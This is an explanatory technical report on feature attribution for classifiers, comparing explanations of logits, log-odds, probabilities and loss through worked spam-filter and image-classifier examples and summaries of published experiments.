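# What feature attribution methods explain about a classifier's output: logits, probabilities, log-odds, loss and causes

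## Which number does a feature attribution explain?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Everyday examples of classification include recognising a face, sorting mail and grading homework (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The input is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of an email or the columns of a loan application. In a large model, millions of learned numbers may contribute to the result, so nobody can tell by reading the program why it put an input in a particular class. One response is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number meant to express how much that feature mattered to the model's output.

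"The model's output" is ambiguous because a classifier computes several numbers in making a prediction, and an attribution can explain any of them. Simple formulas relate these numbers, but the formulas are nonlinear, so a feature that accounts for a large change in one number may account for a small change in another.

### Logits, probabilities, log-odds and loss

The raw score that a classifier computes for a class is its logit. The softmax function turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

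p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over every class. The results are positive and add up to 1.

Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities. Two classes with logits 5 and 1 receive probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018, and so do two classes with logits 105 and 101, because the extra 100 cancels in the division. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), a paper on attribution in language models, concludes that a change in one logit does not by itself show that the model's behaviour has changed. Most of the change may be a shift that all the classes share.

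The log-odds of a class are log(p / (1 - p)), where p is the probability of that class. They are zero when p is one half and can take any positive or negative value. With two classes, the log-odds of one class are its logit minus the other's, which is 4 in the case above. Many two-class models compute only this number, s, and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(-s)). Practitioners often call s "the logit" too. This is harmless with two classes, but with three or more, the log-odds of a class depend on the logits of all the other classes as well as its own, so the two terms refer to different quantities.

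The remaining number, the loss, measures how wrong an output is, so calculating it requires the true label as well as the model. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. SHAP's *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, a software tutorial, computes this loss for a classifier of census records. Among the first ten records, the smallest loss is about 0.0005, where the model gave the true class a probability above 99.9%, and the largest is 1.76, where it gave the true class about 17%.

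### The target score and the baseline

Local attribution explains a model's output for one input, such as one patient's diagnosis, whereas global attribution describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) define a local attribution method as one that takes an input and a function that turns the model's behaviour into a single number, and returns one score per feature. They include the function to specify which number is explained, because a model usually outputs several, such as ten for a classifier with ten classes. The function's value is the target score, and the class it refers to is the target class.

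Researchers do not agree on a standard target score. Lin and colleagues illustrate their definition with an example in which the target score is the probability of the predicted class. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the logit of the target class in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the logarithm of the probability for an ordinary classifier. Nguyen mainly argues that attribution becomes ambiguous when a model generates text token by token, and treats classifiers as the simple case, with a single output to explain. But Nguyen also distinguishes the output from the score and observes that two explanations can concern the same output while attributing different scores, an ambiguity that already exists for classifiers.

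Most attribution methods need a single number to explain, and the software often picks it. In Captum, an attribution library from Meta, the "target" setting selects the output. If a model returns scores for three classes, the user must choose one, and the method explains only that score. According to Captum's *FAQ*, explaining a sum of several outputs requires wrapping the model in a function that computes the sum. The setting determines the class but not the scale. The chosen output is a probability if the network ends with a softmax, and a logit if it stops one step earlier. If a user moves the same line of code from the first network to the second, it will explain a logit instead of a probability, without any error message.

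The SHAP package computes attributions based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Its explainer for tree-based models lets the user choose whether to explain the raw output, the probability or the log loss. The default is the raw output, which is the log-odds for a two-class model built with the XGBoost or LightGBM libraries but a pair of probabilities for a two-class random forest from the scikit-learn library. An analyst who fits both kinds of model to the same data and keeps the defaults will get attributions in different units. According to SHAP's documentation, the attributions for an XGBoost classifier do not add up to the model's predicted probability unless the user applies the sigmoid to their sum.

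An attribution is also a comparison with a baseline, the reference input or set of inputs that stands for features being absent. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices, including a vector of zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training set and, for images, a blurred copy. Many methods aim for completeness, which means that the attributions should add up to the target score at the input minus the target score at the baseline. For these methods, the target score and the baseline together determine the total to be divided among the features.

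Sarpong and Commey show how the choice of baseline changes the attributions for the function f = x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1). They use Integrated Gradients, which adds up the function's slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives 0, because its value is the same in the baseline and the input, and the second receives 1. Both results are correct, and the attributions sum to 1 in each case. If the user supplies no baseline, Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses a baseline of all zeros, whether or not zero is a sensible way to represent absence in the data.

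Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The first item is to state the exact number being explained, and the third is to state the baseline. In their two worked examples, the number being explained is the probability of default for a credit-risk model and a logit for an image classifier. Either choice is legitimate, but readers need to know which one was used to interpret the attributions.

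### Three choices in a removal-based method

Many attribution methods remove features and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 such methods and showed that three choices specify each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the effects.

Most models cannot run on a partial input, so removing features requires a substitute model, F(x_S), that gives an output when only the features in some set S are known and ignores the values of the rest. One way to build it is to set the missing features to zero or to a default such as grey pixels. Another is to average the model's output over many values of the missing features from the data, using either all the values in the data or only those that plausibly accompany the known features. Training a separate model for every set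 of features is also possible but takes more computation. Some popular techniques do not meet the definition. For example, Covert and colleagues argue that blurring an image does not fully remove the features, because large shapes such as mountains remain visible.

The second choice, which behaviour to measure, determines the target score. Covert and colleagues write this behaviour as a function u(S), which gives the target score when only the features in the set S are treated as known. Much of the literature calls this a value function. Many methods use the model's prediction for the class of interest, either unchanged or after a transformation such as the log-odds. Others use the negative loss on that input, so that helpful features raise the value. The loss can also be averaged over a dataset, and the result then describes how much the model's performance depends on a feature. Some methods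 calculate the loss against the model's own full output instead of the true label. They find the features that would suffice to reproduce that output, whether or not it was correct.

With d features there are 2^d sets to consider, far too many for anyone to read, and so the method has to summarise. The simplest summary removes one feature from the complete input:

a_i = u(D) - u(D without i)

where D is the set of all features and a_i is the attribution of feature i. It is also possible to start from an empty input and add one feature, to fit a simple additive formula to many partial inputs, or to average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could arrive. The last of these is the Shapley value. Some methods return a small set of important features and no scores at all.

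The three choices are independent. Covert and colleagues combined them in new ways to produce more than 60 new methods, and their scheme also shows which existing methods differ only in the target score. Occlusion and CXPlain both remove features one at a time by setting them to zero, but occlusion measures the prediction and CXPlain measures the loss. SHAP, LossSHAP and SAGE remove features and summarise their influence in the same way, but SHAP explains a prediction, LossSHAP explains the loss on one input, and SAGE explains the loss over a dataset. If two methods in such a group disagree about a feature, neither is necessarily wrong.

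Explaining the loss is fairly common. The shorter companion paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), lists 29 methods in its table, counting variants separately. Of these, 16 explain a prediction and 13 explain some form of loss. Even so, Covert and colleagues found that many earlier papers had examined how to remove features, but only a few had explicitly considered which behaviour to measure.

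Changing the second choice can require almost no extra computation. *KernelSHAP*, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs, has an option that switches the target score from probability to log-odds. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of models that make quick decisions, used both settings on the same partial inputs. The switch required no further queries to the model because the log-odds can be calculated from the probabilities already collected in the first run.

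### Gradient methods

Gradient methods differentiate the model's output with respect to each feature, which measures how the output responds to an infinitesimally small change in the input. Because they don't remove features, they fall outside the scheme of Covert and colleagues. They still need a target score, because a derivative is always the derivative of a particular function. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with the simplest gradient method, which uses the gradient itself as the attribution. In their example, they select the probability of the predicted class and then differentiate it. If they had selected the logit, they would have obtained the slope of a different function.

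The code a user writes may not show which number an attribution explains. The sample code in Captum's documentation for Integrated Gradients loads an image classifier that returns ten class probabilities, then computes attributions for class 3. The call doesn't mention probability, and the attributions explain one only because this network returns probabilities.

### A running example

A very small classifier is enough to show the differences between target scores. Take a spam filter with two yes/no features: whether a message contains the word "free" and whether it contains the word "winner". Each feature is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, and the filter computes

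log-odds of spam = -1 + 3(free) + 2(winner)

The message to explain contains both words, and the baseline contains neither. The two words can be present or absent in only four combinations, so one table can show every possible output of the filter. The values in the last column apply if the message really is spam.

| Words present | Log-odds of spam | Probability of spam | Loss if the message is spam |
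|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | -1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| "winner" only | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| "free" only | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Both | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

Applying the sigmoid to each entry in the log-odds column gives the probability beside it, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the loss. Of the three choices, removal here means setting a word's feature to 0, the behaviour is whichever column we choose to explain, and we have not yet chosen a summary.

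The simplest summary is the change in the chosen number when "free" is removed from the message. Removing it moves the filter from the bottom row to the row for "winner" only. The log-odds fall by 3, from 4 to 1. The probability falls by 0.251, from 0.982 to 0.731. The loss rises by 0.295, from 0.018 to 0.313. All three changes are correct measures of how much "free" mattered, and the model, message, baseline and summary are the same for each.

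The 3 and the 0.251 are in different units, so they don't show that the word mattered twelve times as much on one account as on the other. Comparisons between methods can easily go wrong in the same way. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) guards against this by requiring all the methods in one comparison to explain the same function of the input. Otherwise, a difference in what the methods explain could be mistaken for a difference in how well they explain it. The study compares feature rankings within each of its two models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, but never compares the sizes of attributions across the two.

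## Does it matter whether the logit, the log-odds or the probability is explained?

In the spam filter, removing "free" changes the log-odds, the probability and the loss by more than removing "winner" does, so "free" ranks higher whichever column of the table we explain. Log-odds and probabilities always give the same ranking when the method uses only the slopes at a single input, so choosing between them then affects only the units. The ranking can change if we explain the logit of one class or use a method that adds up slopes from many inputs.

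### How the gradients are related

The gradient of a score is the list of its slopes, one for each feature. Write z_t for the logit of the target class t, p for its probability, and z_s for the logit of any other class s. In the softmax formula, p has exp(z_t) on top, and 1 - p has the other classes' exponentials. When we divide p by 1 - p and take the logarithm, the shared denominator cancels:

log-odds = z_t - log Σ_{s≠t} exp(z_s)

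Differentiating with respect to the features gives

∇log-odds = ∇z_t - Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇z_s, where α_s = exp(z_s) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(z_k)

The log-odds gradient is therefore the target logit's gradient minus a weighted average of the other logits' gradients. The weights α_s are the probabilities softmax would return if the target class were left out, so the other class with the largest logit gets the largest weight. Suppose the logits are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and -2 for truck. With cat as the target, dog has a weight of 0.982 and truck 0.018, so the log-odds gradient is close to the cat logit's gradient minus the dog logit's gradient.

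The other two scores depend on the log-odds alone. The probability is the sigmoid of the log-odds, which has slope p(1 - p), and taking the logarithm of p divides that slope by p. By the chain rule,

∇log p = (1 - p) ∇log-odds

∇p = p(1 - p) ∇log-odds

Both multipliers are positive and apply to every feature alike, so at any one input these three scores give the features the same ranking and the same signs. If we treat the spam filter's two features as continuous, its log-odds have slopes of 3 and 2 at every message. The probability has slopes of 0.053 and 0.035 for the message with both words, and 0.590 and 0.393 for a message with neither. The probability slopes are about eleven times larger for the message with neither word, but their ratio is 3 to 2 in both cases.

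If the target class is the true class, the loss is L = -log p, so its gradient is the log-probability's gradient with the sign reversed. Since p = exp(-L), it follows that ∇p = -p ∇L. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive the softmax and loss gradients in detail, but the printed version of this last relation has a sign error because it differentiates -exp(L) instead of exp(-L).

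The logit is the exception. Its gradient is ∇z_t, with nothing subtracted. Take a classifier with two features and two classes:

cat = 5a + b

dog = 5a

Feature a might measure fur, which counts equally towards both animals, and feature b might measure something only cats have. The log-odds of cat are the difference between the logits, which is b. At a = b = 1, the probability of cat is 0.731, and the slopes are as follows.

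| Target score | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of cat | 5 | 1 |
| Log-odds of cat | 0 | 1 |
| Log-probability of cat | 0 | 0.269 |
| Probability of cat | 0 | 0.197 |

The cat logit makes fur five times as important as b, yet no change in a can alter the probability of cat at all.

Fur regains some importance if we add a third class without fur, such as truck, with a logit of 0. At a = b = 0, dog and truck each have a weight of 0.5, so the slope of cat's log-odds for a is 5 - 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. At a = b = 1, the weight on dog has risen to 0.993 and the slope for a has fallen to 0.03, because once fur has ruled out truck, more fur barely raises cat's log-odds. The slope for b is 1 at both points, so a has the larger slope at the first point and b has the larger slope at the second.

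### Changing the logits without changing the classifier

The cat logit is misleading because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. This property, called shift invariance, holds whether the amount is a constant, like the extra 100 in the earlier example, or depends on the input. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add an arbitrary function of the input, g(x), to every logit. The probabilities and the loss stay the same at every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g. By choosing g, we can give any one logit's gradient any pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

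Lerma and Lucas point out that this could happen unintentionally. Two training runs might produce networks with the same probabilities around an input but very different logit gradients. Suppose each of two features raises all the logits equally, so neither affects any probability. The logit gradient could still rank the first feature far above the second in one network and far below it in the other.

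In a follow-up, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, in this way. They explained its outputs with Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap by weighting the channels of a late layer by the average slope of the target score. To every logit they added ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, which left all the probabilities unchanged. The logit heatmaps moved to the top-left corner of the picture, whether the target class was a soccer ball or a maze, while the probability heatmaps stayed the same. Further training would not repair the network, because the added term does not affect the loss.

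This demonstration required tampering with the model, but a shared offset can also be large in an unmodified one. *Every Component Is a Lookup* reports that the logits of GPT-2, an early language model, lie around -100. The paper tested AttnLRP, a method that passes the target score backward through the network while conserving its total. When AttnLRP explained the raw logit, the attributions had to add up to this arbitrary negative number. Their sum was negative on 99.5% of examples, and the method scored 6% on a faithfulness test where chance is about 50%. The paper therefore subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the target logit or, where a natural alternative answer existed, explained the difference between the two answers' logits.

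Class activation maps, a simpler predecessor of Grad-CAM, have the same weakness. They multiply each channel of the last layer by the weight that connects it to the target class. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, show that adding the same amount to one channel's weights for every class does not change the probabilities but brightens the map wherever that channel is active. Subtracting a large enough amount makes the channel's positive evidence negative. To fix this, they train a second output branch that gives each class its own sigmoid, so that a shift shared by all classes no longer cancels out.

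The remedy had mixed results. Oh and Noh measured how much confidence a network lost when they used the heatmap to mask the image. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 network that classified cars, the average drop fell from 29.5% to 3.7%. For the plain maps on a VGG-16 network that classified the same cars, it rose from 31.5% to 43.6%. The new maps also describe the new branch, but the original softmax branch still makes the classification.

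Srinivas and Fleuret propose that logit gradients usually look sensible, even though they can be arbitrary, because they reflect a second model implicit in the classifier. We can read exp(z_i) as an unnormalised joint density over inputs and classes. The gradient of a logit then shows how to make an image more typical of its class, rather than what separates that class from the others. If this density resembles the real distribution of images, the gradients will look meaningful.

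To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. One version was ordinary, one had an added objective that pulled its hidden density towards the data, one had an objective that pushed it away, and one had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each version's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured the loss of accuracy. The version pulled towards the data and the one with the gradient penalty lost the least accuracy, and the version pushed away lost the most. Gradients from the two best versions even identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This supports the proposal, although the gradient penalty worked surprisingly well without any explicit training on the density, and Srinivas and Fleuret did not settle why. They advise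 practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

### The case for logits

The multiplier p(1 - p) in a probability gradient is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. Within a single map, every slope shrinks by the same factor, so in exact arithmetic the relative importance of the features doesn't change. The shrinkage is a problem when we compare maps between inputs, because a confident prediction will seem to have no important features. It is also a problem if the slopes become so small that noise obscures them. Srinivas and Fleuret raise the concern about noise for the loss, whose gradient also approaches zero for confident predictions.

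They also show that loss gradients can be manipulated, even though shifts shared by all the logits don't affect them. Adding a tiny, very rapid sine wave to the loss barely changes its value anywhere but can change its gradient enormously, so two classifiers that behave almost identically can have very different loss gradients. Manipulating the logits is still worse, because it doesn't change the classifier's behaviour at all.

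Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general, including for methods that add up gradients along a path. They recommend logits for methods such as Grad-CAM that take the gradient at a single input and so suffer from vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the only benchmark in this report that compares the two choices by family of method, found the opposite pattern. Grad-CAM and its relatives tended to do better with probabilities, and path methods with logits. Lerma and Lucas also note that the original description of Grad-CAM uses logits, while some implementations use probabilities.

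The log-probability is a third candidate. Its gradient is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by 1 - p. This multiplier does not vanish when the probability is low, but it still vanishes when the model is confident. The log-odds do not change when the same amount is added to every logit, and their gradient has no multiplier that shrinks it as the model becomes confident.

Another argument for logits is that they sometimes suit the user's question better. In the cat example, a map of the log-odds leaves out the fur, which is right for explaining why the model chose cat over dog but unhelpful for finding the animal in the picture. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, found that logit explanations were better at locating objects and probability explanations better at showing the contrast between classes. They would choose between the two case by case. They also warn against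 judging an explanation by how well it outlines the object, because a model may have relied on something else in the image.

Some methods explain only the logit because the softmax is difficult for them to handle. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which measures how much each component of a language model contributes to an output, attributes the logit and leaves probabilities to future work. The paper acknowledges that the method therefore misses components that act by suppression, such as certain attention heads in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name.

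### Why this class and not another?

Wang and Wang observe that people who ask why an image belongs to one class usually mean "rather than some other class". They propose taking a method's attributions for the target class and subtracting a weighted average of its attributions for the other classes. Their weights are the α_s above, so for plain gradients this "weighted contrast" is the gradient of the log-odds. They prove that, for gradients, Grad-CAM and several related methods, the weighted contrast matches an explanation of the probability up to a constant factor. A user can therefore get it by explaining the probability instead of the logit, without running the method once per class.

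A bird classifier gave one photograph a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. Wang and Wang blurred the pixels that each attribution method marked as evidence against albatross, which should have raised the albatross probability. It rose to 0.835 with the weighted contrast but fell below 0.05 with the ordinary Grad-CAM map of the albatross logit. The logit maps for both species had mostly marked the bird, which was evidence for either species.

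They tested this more systematically on five datasets of similar-looking classes, including CUB-200, which has photographs of 200 bird species. They kept only the regions with positive attributions for a class, blurred the rest, and measured that class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. They used only images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. On CUB-200, the top class's share averaged 0.710 before any blurring. Keeping only its positive regions raised this to 0.752 with Grad-CAM on logits and to 0.845 with the weighted contrast.

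Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird experiment with their own code. They also blurred the same number of pixels for both methods, so that neither had an advantage from removing more of the image. Their results for Grad-CAM with blurring were very similar to the original results.

| Class and regions kept | Before blurring | Grad-CAM on logits | Weighted contrast |
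|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class, negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second class, negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The second class gives the clearest evidence. Keeping only its negative regions should lower its share, but with the logit maps the share rose from 0.288 to 0.402. The logit maps for the top two classes looked much alike, so they could hardly show what favoured one class over the other.

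These differences need not come from an arbitrary offset shared by all 200 classes. Wang and Wang also tried subtracting the plain average of the other classes' maps, which removes any such offset. The result was almost the same as the original logit map, because the positive and negative maps of the other classes largely cancelled. The logit maps still contained evidence shared by the few leading classes. Subtracting the average logit, as the GPT-2 experiment did, is the same kind of unweighted contrast. It removes the offset but does little to separate a class from its closest rival. Subtracting only the strongest rival separates those two but ignores a third class that may also be close.

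In a second experiment, Wang and Wang used plain gradients on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They nudged the pixels of 50,000 images in the direction each explanation indicated and recorded the effect on nine networks. Following the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy most. The logit gradient raised the logit, but larger rises in the logit did not bring larger rises in accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern after correcting an equation and learning from Wang and Wang that each pixel's change had been limited to 0.003, not the 0.001 stated in their paper.

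They also identify the main limit of this evidence, which is that every result uses the class probability as its measure. An explanation of the probability should therefore be expected to beat an explanation of the logit, because following the gradient of the probability raises the probability almost by definition. The experiments show that the two explanations differ a lot in practice, but they cannot show that the probability is the right thing to explain.

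The difference between the methods also depends on the images. When Eriksson and colleagues used only images whose second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class had an average probability of 0.985 before blurring. Keeping its positive regions left that average at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. Keeping its negative regions left it at 0.442 and 0.351 respectively, a smaller gap than before. They suggest that the methods differ less here because the weights are spread over many unlikely classes whose maps partly cancel, and because the gradients of a dominant class tend to be three or four times as large as those of the other classes. For a confident prediction, the choice between logit and probability may hardly affect which regions of an image appear to support the class.

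### Adding up slopes along a path

These comparisons all use the gradient at a single input. Integrated Gradients instead adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, and Nguyen used it to test how much the target score matters in a language model. At each step, such a model acts as a classifier whose classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. Nguyen had OLMoE-1B-7B answer the first 120 questions in the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, with at most 16 tokens per answer. For the baseline, Nguyen replaced the vectors that represent the tokens with zeros.

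Nguyen explained the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the generated tokens, kept everything else the same, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
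| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The first two rows are unsurprising because the logit leaves out the competing tokens. But the log-probability and the probability agree least in the table, even though they rank features identically at each individual input.

The reason is that the multiplier between them changes along the path. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, Integrated Gradients computes

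for log p: A_i = (x_i - x'_i) ∫ ∂log p/∂x_i dα

for p: A_i = (x_i - x'_i) ∫ p · ∂log p/∂x_i dα

where x' is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. At one point, p is a single number that scales all the features alike. Under the integral, it makes each stretch of the path count in proportion to the probability there. A feature that acts while the token is still very unlikely can earn a lot of log-probability but almost no probability.

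Suppose three features take effect one after another along the path. The first raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.1, the second from 0.1 to 0.5, and the third from 0.5 to 0.99. Each feature's attribution is the change in the score while that feature takes effect.

| Feature | Log-odds | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.01 to 0.1) | 2.40 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| Second (0.1 to 0.5) | 2.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 |
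| Third (0.5 to 0.99) | 4.60 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

At every point on this path, only one feature has any slope, so the same feature matters for all three scores. Yet the features' final ranking for the log-probability is exactly the reverse of their ranking for the probability, and the log-odds gives a third ranking. Rankings can reverse like this only if the features' relative slopes change along the path. In the spam filter the relative slopes stay the same, so Integrated Gradients would divide any of these scores between "free" and "winner" in the ratio 3 to 2.

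Lerma and Lucas had already seen a sign of this in an image classifier. Their heatmaps for the probability and the log-probability looked almost the same with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at one input, but differed visibly with RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that accumulates gradients along a path.

Some of the disagreement between rankings in Nguyen's experiment may be numerical error. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the selection changes abruptly as the input moves along the path, so the attributions often failed to add up to the change in the score. In a test on 60 of the questions, the median discrepancy was 56% of the change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Repeating the attribution of one score with different numbers of steps would show how much of the disagreement is numerical error. The experiment also covers only one attribution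 method, one model and short answers. A smoother model might give higher correlations.

The multiplier can matter in any sum of gradients, even without a path. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of finding the training documents responsible for a language model's answer. The methods it tests compare gradients with respect to the model's weights, and the relation ∇log p = (1 - p) ∇log-odds holds for those too. A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and with the usual loss, the factor 1 - p shrinks the contribution of tokens that the model predicts confidently. These can be the tokens that state the fact in question.

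Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts so that they would know which documents had supplied each one. One setting had 50 facts with 50 documents each, and an equal number of irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the questions. A simple method that directly compares gradients recovered 1% of the right documents with the usual loss and 35% with the log-odds. When the method counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, these figures rose to 30% and 100%.

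## What do occlusion methods and LIME estimate?

Occlusion removes a feature completely and measures how far the target score falls, instead of measuring slopes. In an early version, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey patch across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position (described in Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017, *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*). LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many random combinations of features and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. Both methods need only those outputs, so they work with any classifier.

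### Removing one feature at a time

In the spam filter, occluding "free" lowers the probability of spam by 0.251 and occluding "winner" lowers it by 0.101. These drops add up to 0.352, but removing both words lowers the probability by 0.713, because when only one word is removed, the other keeps the probability fairly high. If either word alone were enough to bring the probability close to 1, occlusion would give both words a score near zero. On the log-odds scale, the drops are 3 and 2, which add up to the full change of 5, because this filter adds the words' effects on that scale.

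In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed three ways to measure the drop. Here p is the probability of the class with the feature known, and p′ is its probability with the feature removed. The odds are p / (1 - p), and base-2 logarithms give results in bits.

| Measure | Formula | "free" | "winner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of probabilities | p - p′ | 0.251 | 0.101 |
| Information difference | log₂ p - log₂ p′ | 0.426 | 0.157 |
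| Weight of evidence | log₂ odds(p) - log₂ odds(p′) | 4.33 | 2.89 |

"Free" matters about 2.5 times as much as "winner" on the first measure, 2.7 times on the second and 1.5 times on the third. If the message really is spam, the information difference is the rise in the loss, converted to bits.

The weight of evidence becomes infinite if either probability is 0 or 1. To prevent this, Zintgraf and colleagues replace p with (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. With two classes, a probability of 1 becomes odds of 1,001 to 1 (about 10 bits) if there are 1,000 training examples, and 1,000,001 to 1 (about 20 bits) if there are a million. The scores of very confident predictions therefore depend partly on the size of the training set.

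Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko also changed how to remove a feature. Instead of setting it to zero, they averaged the class probability over the values it might have taken:

p′ = Σ_v P(v | other features) × p(class | other features, v)

For simplicity, they replaced the first factor with the overall frequency of each value. Suppose "free" appears in 20% of all messages but in 60% of those that contain "winner". With the overall frequency, removing "free" lowers the probability of spam by 0.201. With the frequency among messages that, like this one, contain "winner", it lowers it by only 0.100, because "winner" already makes "free" more likely.

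Zintgraf and colleagues adapted this method, called prediction difference analysis, to images. A pixel depends heavily on its neighbours, so they drew replacement values that fitted the surroundings. They removed a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, sampled ten plausible replacements given a surrounding patch of 14 by 14, and averaged the resulting class probabilities. Each pixel's score was the average score of all the patches that contained it. A region therefore scored highly only if it affected the prediction and was hard to guess from its surroundings. The maps concentrated more on the object than maps made with replacements from other images, but a single image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

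They also compared scores before and after the softmax. For a photograph of an elephant, the maps for the top three elephant species looked similar before the softmax but differed after it, when the ears favoured one species over the others. This result agrees with Wang and Wang's bird experiments, although it is based on a few selected pictures.

### Weight of evidence

The name of the third measure comes from statistics. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, define the weight of evidence e for a hypothesis h as

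woe(h : e) = log( P(e | h) / P(e | not h) )

It is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule says that P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e). Dividing this by the same expression for "not h" cancels P(e), and taking logarithms gives

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

Suppose 20% of messages are spam, and a word appears in 40% of spam and 5% of other mail. The prior log-odds of spam are log(0.2 / 0.8) = -1.39, using natural logarithms. The word adds log(0.40 / 0.05) = 2.08. The posterior log-odds are 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of two thirds.

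Prediction difference analysis reverses this sum by subtracting the log-odds with the feature unknown from the log-odds with it known. To get the log-odds with the feature unknown, it has to average the probabilities first and then convert the average to log-odds. In this example, 12% of all messages contain the word. The probability of spam is 0.667 with the word and 0.136 without it, and the weighted average is 0.20, which equals the prior. Averaging the log-odds instead would wrongly give a probability of 0.176. When there are other features, the difference is a true weight of evidence only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate and the replacement values have the right frequencies given those features.

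Setting the word's feature to zero measures something else, because the absence of a word is also evidence. Here its absence contributes log(0.60 / 0.95) = -0.46 to the log-odds. Changing the word from present to absent therefore lowers the log-odds by 2.54, whereas making it unknown lowers them by 2.08. Likewise, the -1 in the spam filter's formula is the log-odds for a message that contains neither word, not the prior log-odds of spam.

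Alvarez-Melis and colleagues favour the weight of evidence because it separates the base rate from what the features contribute, and people reason badly when the two are mixed. In one example, a simple classifier judged a breast tumour malignant. The base rate and the tumour's radius and area all counted slightly against malignancy, but the concavity and compactness of its cells counted strongly in favour. That classifier already estimated P(e | h), which most classifiers do not. For a neural network that recognised handwritten digits, the team had to train a second model to estimate it. An error in the second model would appear as an error in the explanation.

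Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, use the same formula to judge attribution methods. Their hypothesis is that a particular set of features is the relevant one, rather than that the input belongs to a class, and their evidence is the method's output over repeated runs. They give a set of r features a prior probability of 1/2^r and estimate its posterior probability as the share of runs that select exactly that set. For a pair of features selected in 45 of 50 runs, the weight of evidence is log(9) - log(1/3) = 3.30. The weight of evidence is infinite if every run selects the pair.

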